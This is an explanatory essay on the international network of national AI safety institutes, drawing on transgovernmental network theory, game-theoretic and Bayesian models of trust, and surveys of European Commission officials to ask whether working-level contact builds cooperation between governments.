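# Networks of national AI safety institutes and their effect on international cooperation

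## AI safety institutes and their international network

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The British and American governments announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. Since November 2024, the institutes and AI offices of nine countries and the European Union have worked together in a standing network, now named the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"). Their staff compare testing methods, run some tests together and publish guidance for other testers. It is a separate and much harder question whether this technical work also changes how governments treat one another, by making them more trusting, more predictable or more concerned about their reputations.

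### What an institute does

According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), the first three institutes all had technical expertise inside government, a mandate confined to the safety of advanced AI, and no power to regulate. They worked on research, standards and cooperation, and testing models was central to each kind of work. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives a similar list. It describes it as unusual for a single government body to do basic research, write guidance and test companies' products before release, and attributes this to how fast the technology moves and how little is known about measuring it.

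The British body, since renamed the AI Security Institute, is a directorate of the science ministry. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for most of the period since 2025, but had changed its name again by November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The members also differ in legal powers. The EU's AI Office enforces a law, while most of the others have no enforcement powers.

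The British institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, describe it as dependent on the goodwill of the leading developers. Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies cooperate partly because a government they refuse might turn to stronger measures. Whatever their motive, much of what an institute knows about unreleased models comes from firms that can stop sharing information, and this dependence shapes what the institute can offer a partner abroad.

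The tests, called evaluations, give a model set tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves. In spring 2026, the British institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic, and published the results as *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One task was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network. The model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed the attack, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. But the simulated company had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the result doesn't show how the model would do against a company that had them.

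A figure like 3 in 10 also depends on the tester's choices, such as which tools the model gets, how its instructions are worded and how a partial success is scored. The AI Security Institute reported in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that members of the Network have agreed testers should state whether they are measuring a model at its best or in expected everyday use. Because of these choices, two honest institutes can publish different numbers for the same model, and neither can tell whether they disagree about the model or only tested it differently unless each knows the other's method. The problem is worse for institutes that mainly use other people's tests. By 2024 the Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to use evaluations from partners abroad. Araujo and colleagues thought Canada and the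 EU might end up in a similar position.

### The Network and its founding texts

The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026) lists the same members as the founding list. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) notes that Kenya is the only African member.

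The Network grew out of agreements between pairs of governments. In April 2024 the American and British institutes signed a memorandum of understanding (a written agreement on how agencies will cooperate, usually not legally binding), and Britain also formed partnerships with Canada and France. The next month, at a summit in Seoul, political leaders from ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). That September, the American secretaries of state and commerce announced the Network's members. The list left out two of the signatories, Germany and Italy, and included Kenya, which had not signed.

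In the Seoul Statement, the leaders affirm the value of cooperating on the science of AI safety and share an "ambition" to build a network. They intend to make their technical methods complementary and interoperable, so that one institute can understand another's results. This "may include" exchanging information about models' capabilities and limits, monitoring harms and incidents, writing evaluations jointly, and setting up shared technical resources. CSIS noted at the time that the statement sets no specific goals and no mechanism for reaching them.

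Six months later the institutes met in San Francisco and issued a mission statement of their own. In that text of 21 November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) named four areas of work:

- research, with members sharing the most relevant results;
- testing, where they would work towards common best practices and might run joint exercises or share results from tests at home;
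- guidance, including common ways of interpreting test results;
- inclusion, which meant giving countries in all regions access to information and tools.

Each of the four items on the list begins with "We plan" and includes "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The preamble adds that members will act "in line with our mandates". An institute can therefore decline to share a result without breaking a commitment, because it decides what is appropriate.

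Neither text is based on a treaty or contains a binding duty or a deadline. They also create no secretariat, budget, complaints procedure or penalty for members that do nothing. This was presumably deliberate, since bodies without regulatory powers can hardly promise much on behalf of their states, and a looser text is quicker to agree on. Something other than legal obligation therefore has to hold the Network together.

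### A network of officials, a treaty body and a summit

Political scientists call an arrangement like this a transgovernmental network, in which specialised units of different governments deal with each other regularly and directly, with little steering by foreign ministries or heads of government. This is working-level contact, meaning contact between the officials and technical staff who do the work rather than between ministers or leaders.

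A treaty organisation binds its members more formally than a technical network does. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) credits the International Civil Aviation Organization, which governments founded in 1944, with replacing a patchwork of national rules with a single global framework. States join such a body by ratifying a convention. They take on obligations in international law, pay for a permanent staff, and must follow a formal procedure to leave. A technical network has none of these requirements, so governments can start or neglect one easily.

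Leaders at summits can make commitments with an authority that no laboratory head has, but they leave the technical work to others. On 9 November 2026 nine heads of state and government and nine company chiefs signed the text that Government.nl published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They undertook, among other things, to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which others have to write, and they recognised that the Network could help make results comparable. Only four of the Network's ten members had a leader among the signatories (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom). The United States, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are based, did not.

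These categories overlap. The Network originated in a leaders' statement, and two American cabinet secretaries announced its members. "Little steering" is a matter of degree and may change with the government in office.

### Trust, predictability and reputation

Three words need fixed meanings, since people often use them as if they were one.

Trust is the belief that a counterpart will honour an arrangement even when it could gain by breaking it. Expecting a partner to do what already suits it does not require trust. Predictability is how accurately one body can forecast its counterpart's actions, whether or not it likes them. Reputation is what others infer about a body's future conduct from its past conduct. A body that values its reputation has a reason to behave well, but only if the relevant people are watching and their bad opinion would harm it.

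Suppose two institutes agree to warn each other of serious findings before publication, but one stays silent whenever a finding would embarrass a company in its own country. After the fourth or fifth silence, its partner no longer trusts it but can predict the next silence with near certainty from its reputation. That prediction is still useful because the partner now knows which models it must test for itself.

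In September 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relayed reports from unnamed sources that the White House had asked the two companies to keep new models from the British institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If that is right, the British could have seen the delay coming. But it is unclear whether it is right, or at least what the policy had meant in practice, because the British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier. By October, a British minister said that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including one from Google. He described a relationship with Washington built on trust, but also said, in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister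 says*, that a country which depends on technology from abroad must be "clear-eyed" about how long its access will last. Nothing in these accounts shows that the Americans broke a promise, so they are little evidence of whether the Americans are trustworthy, but the minister's second remark shows how much a partner can want predictability even when relations are friendly.

A foreign colleague might trust the American centre's staff completely and still not know what they will be free to do from one month to the next. In April 2026 the centre's new director lost the job within days of being hired. The next one resigned after a few months, and the centre stopped publishing its research.

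### What would count as an effect

It is unclear whether working-level contact among the institutes raises trust, improves predictability, or gives members a reputation they want to keep, and whether any of these effects changes what governments do. The Network is only two years old, and officials in other fields have run similar networks for much longer, so most of the evidence has to come from those fields.

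*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes a table of indicators for cross-border cooperation, such as membership of the institutes' network, joint evaluations, information-sharing memoranda and joint safety notices. These are reasonable measures of activity, but a country could score well on all of them without ever telling a partner anything it would rather have kept to itself. Evidence of an effect on cooperation would have to look more like one of the following.

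The clearest sign that contact between institutes has achieved something would be a member sharing information it would otherwise have withheld. Some sharing doesn't count, because competitors have reason to exchange safety information that gives away little advantage even if they don't trust each other. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares this to Boeing and Airbus collaborating on aviation safety. The Canadian institute, in a 2026 piece that otherwise argues for as much openness as possible, says evaluators should withhold data sets on chemical, biological or cyber weapons and the details of tricks that defeat a model's safeguards. Sharing that sort of material with each other in confidence would count, if the institutes would not have done so before they knew each other.

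Aligned methods would be another effect, provided that institutes change how they test and do more than co-sign a document. The Network's first best-practice guidance, finished in July 2026, builds on a NIST publication. Earlier that year, NIST (2026) had observed that the members' emerging consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. Converging on the strongest member's draft still aligns methods and may be good for measurement, but it is weaker evidence of trust.

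The most important effect would probably be a better response to a crisis, which is also the hardest effect to observe. If a model caused harm in several countries at once, institutes might act sooner if their staff already knew whom to call and how much to trust what they were told. Finally, contact between institutes might make a later agreement easier by giving negotiators ready-made definitions and tests. The Paris Declaration's mention of the Network is only weak evidence of this, since the leaders might have signed the same text if the Network had never met.

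Goodwill at meetings does not settle any of these. Staff who share a technical problem tend to get on and may sincerely intend to help each other, but they do not decide which models a company releases to whom, or what their own governments classify. They also work for governments with their own interests. In the statement that welcomed the Network's consensus, NIST said CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in its discussions, as one would expect of a government agency, and the other members do the same for their own countries. Warm relations may also predate the Network. Most of its members were close partners of the United States long before the first AI safety institute was founded, so trust between them in 2026 does not by itself show that the meetings contributed to it.

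## Theory of how regular contact between officials builds trust

In *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations*, Keohane and Nye (1974) described transgovernmental relations, the direct dealings between parts of different governments. They argued that political scientists left out these dealings when they treated a state abroad as one actor with one set of aims. They thought such relations were easier when officials had extensive personal contact and when departments of the same government had conflicting interests. An environment ministry that keeps losing arguments to the industry ministry at home has a reason to seek allies in other countries' environment ministries, and an international organisation can help it find them.

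The American international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter built a programme for world politics on this observation. In *The Real New World Order* (1997), she argued that states were splitting into separate parts, such as courts, regulators and legislatures, each of which was building its own ties abroad. Regulators preferred to do this through memoranda of understanding, the kind of document the British and American AI institutes signed in 2024. Heads of government and legislatures do not negotiate or sign these memoranda, which therefore depend on the agencies' good faith. In *A New World Order* (2004), Slaughter suggested why this good faith might last. Networks spread news about their members as well as their work, which makes them "bearers of reputation", so an official who lets one colleague down can expect the others to hear of it.

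Kal Raustiala, also an international lawyer, focused more on how networks affect treaties. In *The Architecture of International Cooperation* (2002), he examined networks of securities, competition and environmental regulators and concluded that they make new treaties easier to negotiate, fill gaps where a treaty is politically impossible, and give weak administrations the capacity to carry out what their governments have signed. He also found that weaker agencies adopt rules from stronger ones. Slaughter reports that one regulator told Raustiala that a main result of the American securities commission's work abroad was to spread the "regulatory gospel" of US law.

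That last finding can be explained without trust. A small country's regulator may adopt American rules because the Americans run the training courses and supervise the largest market. The wider literature is also of limited help because, according to Newman and Zaring (2013) in *Regulatory Networks*, political scientists have mostly studied how members wield power inside networks, while lawyers have described the networks and asked whether they are legitimate. The argument that contact builds trust therefore has to be pieced together, and it involves at least four mechanisms. Officials may keep their word because they will meet again. They may learn from experience which counterparts are reliable. They may come to share professional standards that make cheating shameful. Or they may need each other as allies in disputes with the rest of their own governments.

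### Repeated dealing

Take again the two institutes that have agreed to warn each other of serious findings before publication. Each year counts as one round, in which each institute either keeps the arrangement or breaks it. Game theorists describe such a round with a few payoffs:

- T (temptation) is what an institute gets if it breaks the arrangement while its partner keeps it.
- R (reward) is what each gets if both keep it.
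- P (punishment) is what each gets if both break it.

T is larger than R, which is larger than P. An institute that keeps the arrangement while its partner breaks it gets less than P. δ (delta) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an institute values the next round compared with the present one.

Assume that each institute cooperates until its partner breaks the arrangement, and after that never cooperates again. An institute that always keeps its word gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If it breaks its word, it gets T once and P from then on, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the arrangement is at least as good as breaking it when

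δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. An institute with a δ of 0.6 gets 7.5 from keeping its word and 6.5 from breaking it, so it cooperates. With a δ of 0.4, it gets 5 from keeping its word and about 5.7 from breaking it, so it defects. The calculation doesn't include whether the two staffs like each other.

So far we have assumed that the two institutes are sure to meet again. Now suppose that the channel between them closes after each round with probability q, and that neither gains anything from it after that. The next round is worth less because it may never happen, so δ(1 − q) replaces δ and must pass the same threshold of 0.5.

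| Chance of closure per round (q) | δ(1 − q), with δ = 0.6 | Value of keeping the arrangement | Value of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.54 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

The institute cares about the future equally in all three rows, but it does better to cheat when the chance of closure is one in four. Cheating becomes the better choice once q rises above about 0.17. Its partner can make the same calculation and may stop cooperating first, so expecting a channel to close can end cooperation while the channel is still open. This matters for a network without a treaty or a budget, which governments can neglect with almost no penalty. A treaty might help mainly by lowering q, even if nobody enforced it.

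Frequent meetings help in this model because they shorten the wait for the next round. The central bankers on the Basel Committee, who coordinate bank supervision, met four times a year when Slaughter wrote about them. If the two institutes also met quarterly, and the payoffs kept their proportions, the annual figure of 0.45 would become about 0.82 per quarter, well above the threshold.

That only works if the partner discovers a breach before the next meeting. With δ at 0.6 and no risk of closure, an institute that breaches gains 2 immediately but loses future cooperation worth 3 if it is discovered. Its partner must therefore discover at least two-thirds of breaches for honesty to be worthwhile. That may be difficult when the agreement is to share findings, because an institute that withholds a finding looks the same as one that found nothing.

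A wider network could increase the penalty for a breach, since nine other members might react as well as the one that suffered, but it isn't clear what they would do. Slaughter compares government networks with networks of merchants, in which a trader who defaults loses customers to a rival and may lose access to the whole trade. A regulator with a bad reputation suffers "social and professional opprobrium" and little else, because its foreign colleagues can't switch to another regulator in the same country. She also finds it hard to imagine officials expelling a member, because governments are so reluctant to censure one another. In the formula, a mild punishment means a P close to R. If P is 2.5 instead of 1, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and an institute with a δ of 0.6 will cheat even if the channel never closes.

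She suggests ways to make reputation a stronger incentive. A network could withhold the information it collects from members who break its rules, or choose committee members partly by their record. Suspension may deter better than expulsion, since an expelled member has nothing left to lose. These measures would work only if members value what the network provides.

Some cooperation doesn't depend on any of this. Slaughter calls agreements between regulators "self-enforcing", because each can enforce its own national law better if the others do what they agreed. In such cases T is no larger than R, so even a body that doesn't care about the future at all gains nothing by breaking the arrangement. Much of what AI institutes do together may be of this kind. An institute that explains how it scores a partial success gives up little and gets comparable results in return. Years of smooth cooperation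 on such matters would be useful, but they would be little evidence of what either institute would do with a finding that it had reason to hide.

### Learning about a counterpart

The repeated game assumes that each side already knows what the other wants, which real partners have to find out. Suppose an institute starts with no idea whether a new counterpart is reliable, and puts the probability at 0.5. Reliable bodies honour a request 95% of the time. Unreliable ones honour it 60% of the time, since many requests cost them nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the probability that the counterpart is reliable after it has honoured three requests:

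(0.5 × 0.95³) / (0.5 × 0.95³ + 0.5 × 0.60³) = 0.857 / (0.857 + 0.216) ≈ 0.80.

The factor of 0.5 cancels out, and the belief has risen from 0.5 to 0.8. If the requests were so easy that unreliable bodies would have honoured them 90% of the time, the same three favours would raise it only to 0.857 / (0.857 + 0.729), or about 0.54. The institute would need about 26 of these easier favours to reach 0.8, compared with three of the harder ones.

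An institute therefore learns little about its counterpart from easy exchanges, however pleasant they are. After the three easy favours, it can forecast with about 93% confidence that the counterpart will honour the next easy request, but it still has almost no idea how the counterpart would treat a difficult one.

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that to reassure a wary counterpart, a state has to send a costly signal, an action that a trustworthy state would be willing to take and an untrustworthy one would not. If the signal is too small, an untrustworthy state will imitate it, and if it is too large, even a trustworthy state won't risk it. Kydd's main historical case was the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet Union made military concessions that a government bent on expansion would have been unlikely to make.

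One well-chosen request can show as much about a partner's reliability as many others. If reliable bodies would honour it 80% of the time and unreliable ones only 20%, honouring it once raises the estimated probability that a body is reliable from 0.5 to 0.8. An AI institute might be asked, for example, to tell a partner in confidence about a serious flaw in a model from its own country's leading company. Attending a workshop or signing a joint document requires so little of an institute that a partner should hardly revise its opinion.

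In this model, one refusal can outweigh several honoured requests. If the counterpart that honoured three moderately hard requests refuses a fourth, the belief that it is reliable falls from 0.80 to about 0.33, because reliable bodies refuse only 5% of such requests, while unreliable ones refuse 40%.

This is too harsh on AI institutes, since a company or their own government may forbid them to share what a partner asks for. Suppose these bans block 30% of requests, and the partner knows the rate but can't tell which refusals they caused. A favour is then as informative as before, but a refusal is much less informative and lowers the belief only from 0.80 to about 0.70. If the partner knows that a company forced the refusal, the belief should stay at 0.80, because the refusal reveals nothing about the institute.

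Regular contact may therefore be most valuable for what officials learn about each other's constraints. Slaughter makes this argument about open quarrels, such as those between the EU and the United States over bananas and hormone-treated beef. She thinks the trade officials on both sides probably often agreed about the rules, and that powerful interests at home then overruled them. Each side learns from a public fight how much freedom the other has to act, and officials can see their opponents as people acting in good faith under constraints they can't remove. She also expects conflict within networks to strengthen trust over time, though she admits that her examples are anecdotal.

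The argument is weakest where officials' interests conflict. Slaughter, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, accepts that people tend to reveal what they really want only when they believe their interests largely coincide. She assumes that members of a well-run network are professionals whose interests converge enough to meet this condition. That may be true of two laboratories with the same measurement problem, but it is less likely once a finding could damage one country's industry and help another's. Officials then have the least reason to speak freely, even though they have the most to learn about each other.

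### Shared professional norms

Members of a group can also stop wanting to cheat, or become too embarrassed to. Slaughter borrows this idea from research on close-knit communities, such as sheep farmers and diamond merchants, who enforce their own rules without going to court. Such groups are small, their members meet face to face and think alike, and they can reward a cooperative member with a central role and exclude a difficult one. She finds the same features in many government networks. The founders of the Basel Committee allowed each member no more than two representatives, and the committee can enforce its agreements only through mutual monitoring and peer pressure.

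In the repeated game, shame lowers T, the payoff from a breach. If T falls from 5 to 3.5, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and cooperation survives the one-in-four chance of closure that ended it before. Shared norms could therefore sustain cooperation in a fragile network where self-interest alone would not.

Regular contact might also change what officials think their interests are. Slaughter draws on the German political scientist Thomas Risse, who distinguishes bargaining, in which each side pursues a fixed aim, from arguing, in which each side is open to persuasion. Risse gives examples of governments that first denied human rights abuses, then accepted the norms only in words, and came to accept them sincerely after long exchanges with campaigners. He expects arguing to work best in informal networks whose members are unsure of their interests or know little about the problem. AI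 testing fits that description fairly well, since nobody has had long to form a fixed position on how to measure a model's abilities.

It is less clear that the relevant norms are about keeping promises to foreigners. A scientist may share all the standards of good laboratory practice with a colleague abroad and still keep quiet when the ministry orders it. Testers probably agree most firmly on standards for testing, such as reporting the conditions, not exaggerating, and letting others repeat the work. These standards make an institute's published results more believable but don't oblige it to share unpublished ones. People who already think alike may also be the ones who join networks, and only surveys of officials before and after they take part can separate this from the effect of the network itself.

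Slaughter suspects that the wish to join a network influences governments more than the fear of exclusion. The group that became the G-20 grew from 22 members to 33 because a number of countries insisted on seats for their ministers, before it shrank to 20. A network could use this wish to join by setting standards of conduct for admission, with a trial period for candidates. Such conditions have the most influence before a country is admitted, so they would affect newcomers to the AI institutes' Network more than its founders, which included most of the governments that already had something to contribute.

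### Alliances against one's own government

Keohane and Nye's point about conflict within governments implies a different kind of trust, in which agencies that want the same thing may support each other against the rest of their own states. In a talk in April 2004, Slaughter said that people like these networks largely because finance ministers who all agree "can use each other to bolster their views domestically". The Basel Committee's decisions are not formally binding, but officials often cite its authority when they argue for action at home.

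Slaughter mostly has favorable cases in mind. She cites the South African judge Richard Goldstone, who said judges under apartheid were more inclined to assert their independence when American observers sat in on their trials. She also reports a less flattering account, by the legal scholar Jonathan Macey, of the Basel Committee's rules on bank capital. Macey argued that the regulators were protecting their own autonomy, and that Japanese officials in particular colluded with foreign ones to gain more discretion over banks at home. Both versions can be true of the same network, and in either case the officials have good reason to rely on each other, because each needs the others' support.

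The effect on relations between states depends on who wins at home. If the allied agencies win, their governments may cooperate more than their leaders had planned. If an agency loses, a minister may conclude that it has been working for foreigners and cut off contact, which raises q and weakens the incentives that repeated dealing had created. An alliance of agencies also makes a state's intentions harder to judge, because its partners hear one thing from the agency and see the government do another.

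AI institutes could use each other in this way. An institute that wants a company to delay a release has a stronger case if two foreign institutes have found the same problem. But most institutes are small units without legal powers, and opposing their ministers would be risky. Slaughter, a leading advocate of networks, said in the 2004 talk that lower-level officials will do nothing important without political leadership, and that the head of state must at least tolerate what they do.

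### Whether an agency's reputation binds its state

Each of these mechanisms works between officials or agencies, but governments make the decisions with the highest stakes. George Downs and Michael Jones argued in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002) that a state has several reputations, which can differ sharply between fields and even between treaties in the same field. On their account, when a state breaches an agreement, other governments use the breach to judge how it will act in similar agreements, but not in all of them. If Downs and Jones are right, an AI institute that faithfully shares its test results earns a good reputation for doing so, but its partners learn little about whether its state would honour a limit on military uses of AI or keep supplying chips.

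However, if reputations stay within their fields, a quarrel over tariffs need not spoil cooperation on testing. Slaughter would probably reply that the agency is the right unit to judge anyway. She considers it an advantage of networks that outsiders can assess a particular court or regulator separately from its government. For example, a foreign supervisor who wants to know whether a bank is sound needs a reliable counterpart in the central bank, but does not need the country's president to be reliable.

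This reply depends on the agency's power to deliver what it promises. The officials in Slaughter's networks persuade each other abroad and then use what she calls hard power at home, where they can issue rules, open investigations and impose penalties. The central bankers on the Basel Committee could carry out their own agreements. The EU's AI Office comes closest to this position among the Network's members. Most of the others can promise to publish a method or run a test, but they can keep a promise to share what they know about an unreleased model only if the company and the government consent.

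Rachel Brewster's *Unpacking the State's Reputation* (2009) asks who is harmed when a state gets a bad reputation. A leader who expects to leave office soon may take the gains from a breach and leave successors to deal with the consequences. Foreign governments may also blame the breach on that leader and not hold it against the next one. In both cases, the people making the decision have much less reason to consider its future effects. A change of leader can also erase a good record. If an institute has reached a belief of 0.80 about its counterpart and a new government then takes office abroad, it has to judge whether it is still dealing with the same body. If it thinks there is an even chance that the change has made the old record worthless, its belief drops to 0.65.

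Regular contact between officials can build trust that survives a change of leadership, because officials often stay when leaders leave. Career staff who have run joint tests for years can tell a new director what the agency has promised, and their foreign colleagues can still judge them by their past conduct. Central banks and courts have legal safeguards against political interference that strengthen this effect. The AI institutes have had little time to build such continuity, and the American centre has changed its director and name within a few years, so its partners can take little for granted. A large, stable staff would do more to maintain trust than a well-known director.

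The theory also predicts little benefit in a serious crisis. Slaughter wrote that networks of judges and regulators can gradually bring countries closer together but are "unlikely to be of much help" against a serious economic or military threat, and she named a possible conflict with China as something they would not stop. In her later book, she excluded problems that touch vital national security interests from those that officials can settle by discussion. Governments increasingly treat the most capable AI models as that kind of problem. In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, Verdier doubts that such networks can settle conflicts in which one country's gain is another's loss, even in ordinary economic regulation.

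### The accountability objection

If a network worked as its supporters hope, it would give more influence to unelected officials. Slaughter reports the main criticisms. The legal scholar Antonio Perez accused networks of "technocratic elitism", in which officials who share a training come to treat political choices as technical ones and settle them abroad, away from the representatives and interest groups who would get in their way at home. Philip Alston, an international lawyer, complained that networks move decisions into back rooms. The American consumer group Public Citizen objected that industry dominates many of the working groups that align national standards, and that the people affected have no say in their decisions.

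Picciotto (1997), in *Networks in International Economic Integration*, argues that central political institutions have found it increasingly hard to reconcile conflicting interests and have handed more authority to lawyers, economists, accountants and scientific experts. These specialists build networks across borders because general agreements between states are so difficult to reach. On this view, the conditions that give rise to the networks also leave them without political control, so better conduct by officials won't solve the problem. Picciotto also thinks that the informality and confidentiality that attract officials to such contacts deprive the contacts of legitimacy.

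Slaughter argues first that the officials remain answerable at home. Voters and legislatures can hold a regulator responsible for what it does abroad as well as at home, and this is easier with a named official than with a loose assembly of companies, experts and campaigners. She also asks why central bankers, whom many countries deliberately shield from politics, should face tighter political control when they meet foreign colleagues than when they set policy at home. In response to the fear that a secret club makes the world's rules, she points out that the Basel Committee failed when it tried to follow its capital rules with similar ones. She concedes that the worry will become more serious if networks gain the powers she would like them to have.

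The remedies have problems too. Public Citizen wanted American agencies to apply domestic procedure to their work on international standards, with a public record and a comment period, which would let outsiders object before officials settled the matter. But openness also invites lobbying, as Slaughter notes, and citizens can't request documents about discussions they don't know are happening. Drawing on the political scientist Martin Shapiro, she warns that if companies and campaigners are included, the people with the most reason to attend are "experts and enthusiasts", who don't represent the public.

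Networks face a trade-off between oversight and trust. Peer pressure works best in a small group of like-minded people who talk in private, and sending a costly signal often means telling a partner something the public doesn't know. Oversight makes the group larger and its conversations more guarded. A legislature could reduce this conflict by setting the terms of contact, such as what its institute may share, with whom and under what safeguards, while leaving individual exchanges confidential.

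Slaughter observes that even a code of best practice without formal authority may be worrying, because consumers, workers and businesses have probably never challenged the professional consensus behind it. This concern can apply to AI institutes, although most of them, unlike bank supervisors, can't make rules. Their choices about testing can be political, because someone has to decide which dangers are worth measuring and how much risk counts as low. If ten institutes agree on the answers, a legislature that later writes those tests into law may mistake the answers for settled science.

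## Surveys and comparisons of national regulators and supranational bureaucracies

An agency's legal powers, which limit what its officials can promise abroad, are public record. It is harder to tell whether years of work with foreign colleagues change how officials see their job. Political scientists have studied this mainly in Brussels, where national and European officials have met every week for decades.

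### Three kinds of body

A national regulator has legal power to make or enforce rules for companies, while a technical institute only tests products and gives advice. A supranational bureaucracy is a permanent administration that serves an organisation above the member states. The right-hand column of this table describes the leading example, the European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws and enforces many of them. The other columns describe typical bodies, though practice varies between countries.

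| | National regulator | Technical institute without enforcement power | Supranational bureaucracy (European Commission) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and can dismiss its head | Government, head of state or parliament, usually for a fixed term; the law often allows dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity | A minister or the parent agency, which can usually replace the head at any time | Member states and the European Parliament jointly appoint the commissioners for five years; Parliament can remove them all together, but no single government can |
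| Legal powers over companies | Can demand documents, order changes and impose fines | None; tests models by agreement with developers | Can investigate and fine companies in the fields that EU law assigns to it, such as competition |
| Control of its budget | Depends on the legislature or on fees from industry | Depends on the parent body, often from year to year | Member states and the European Parliament set it together |
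| Whom staff answer to | The head of the agency, subject to the courts and the legislature | The parent body and, through it, a minister | The Commission alone; staff may not take instructions from any government |
| What it can promise a foreign counterpart | To use its own powers in a parallel case, within national law | Methods, staff time and joint tests; confidential findings only if others consent | To apply EU law across the whole EU market, but nothing in fields that member states have kept for themselves |

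A competition authority can tell its counterpart abroad that it will investigate the same merger, and then do so. The European Commission also has large powers, but it can't make promises about national security, which the EU treaties leave to the member states.

Most members of the Network are technical institutes within a larger public body, as the British and American ones are. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024), a brief from a Brussels think tank, lists Japan's institute under the Information-technology Promotion Agency and Singapore's testing centre under the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates telecoms and media, although the centre itself has no such powers. South Korea's institute is part of a state research laboratory, and the Canadian and Australian ones are in their countries' industry departments. France's institute links existing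 bodies, including a computer science institute and a measurement laboratory, and has no separate legal personality. Kenya had no dedicated institute when it joined. The EU's AI Office is the only member that is part of a supranational bureaucracy, and its main task is to enforce the AI Act.

The institutes also differ in how far ahead they can budget. According to CFG, the Canadian government set aside C$50 million over five years, while Congress decides the American institute's funding each year. A partner can therefore plan a three-year project more safely with the Canadian institute.

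### Loyalties inside the European Commission

If international work changes officials' loyalties anywhere, it should do so in the European Commission, which selects its own staff and has more power over their careers than almost any other international organisation does. *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization* (Hooghe, 2005) therefore treats the Commission as a crucial test. Hooghe surveyed its most senior career officials twice, and received answers from 105 of 204 in the mid-1990s and from 93 of 230 in 2001–02. She asked them, among other things, whether member states should be the central pillars of the EU and whether the Commission should become its government. She combined the two answers into a measure of support for supranationalism, the view that European institutions should stand above national governments, and the average score was 4.6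 on a scale from 1 (weak support) to 7 (strong support).

Across thirteen policy fields, these officials' average support for taking decisions at EU level was 65%, compared with 56% among national elites and 53% among the public. But this doesn't show that the job had made them more pro-European. Enthusiasts may be more likely to apply, or the Commission may prefer to hire them. Officials may also favour a stronger EU because it would help their own careers or home countries.

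Hooghe separated these explanations by looking at time. Suppose that an official's support for supranationalism is

support = a + b × years of service.

Selection, meaning who applies and whom the Commission hires, happens before officials start work, so it affects the starting level, a. Socialisation, the process by which people take on the norms of a group they have joined, should make b positive because longer exposure should have a larger effect. Self-interest depends on an official's current incentives, not on years of service. Hooghe estimated b while holding constant the official's home country characteristics, political ideology, education abroad, earlier national career and material interests.

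Without these controls, longer service was associated with slightly more support (a correlation of 0.16). With them, each additional year of service was associated with an increase of only 0.014 points on a scale where 4 is neutral, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The 78 officials who had joined before the age of thirty were an exception. For them, b was 0.077, so the same move would take about 13 years. Hooghe's explanation is that new experiences affect people most when they have few earlier ones to compare them with. However, she compared officials with different lengths of service rather than following the same people through their careers. Those with thirty years of service had joined an earlier Commission, which may have attracted more idealists, and any sceptics who joined with them had had thirty years to leave. Either could make b positive even if nobody had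 changed their mind.

The best predictor of supranationalism was whether an official came from a federal country. A Belgian or German tended to be more supranationalist than a Briton or a French person. From the 5th to the 95th percentile of federalism, the predicted score rose from 3.8 to 5.7. Hooghe thinks people who grow up with several layers of government find it easier to accept another. She also calls political ideology and earlier work in a national administration highly significant, but in her results both are significant only at the 15% level, not the usual 5%. Even the federalism finding is less certain than 198 answers would suggest, because the officials came from only fifteen countries and officials from the same country all received the same federalism score.

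Hooghe found less evidence of selection than one might expect. Only about a quarter of the officials gave European ideals as a reason for joining, while 39% mentioned building a career. Officials appointed under Jacques Delors, the most supranationalist president of the period, did not differ significantly from the others. She acknowledges that a proper test would compare successful applicants with rejected ones and with people who never applied, but she had no such data.

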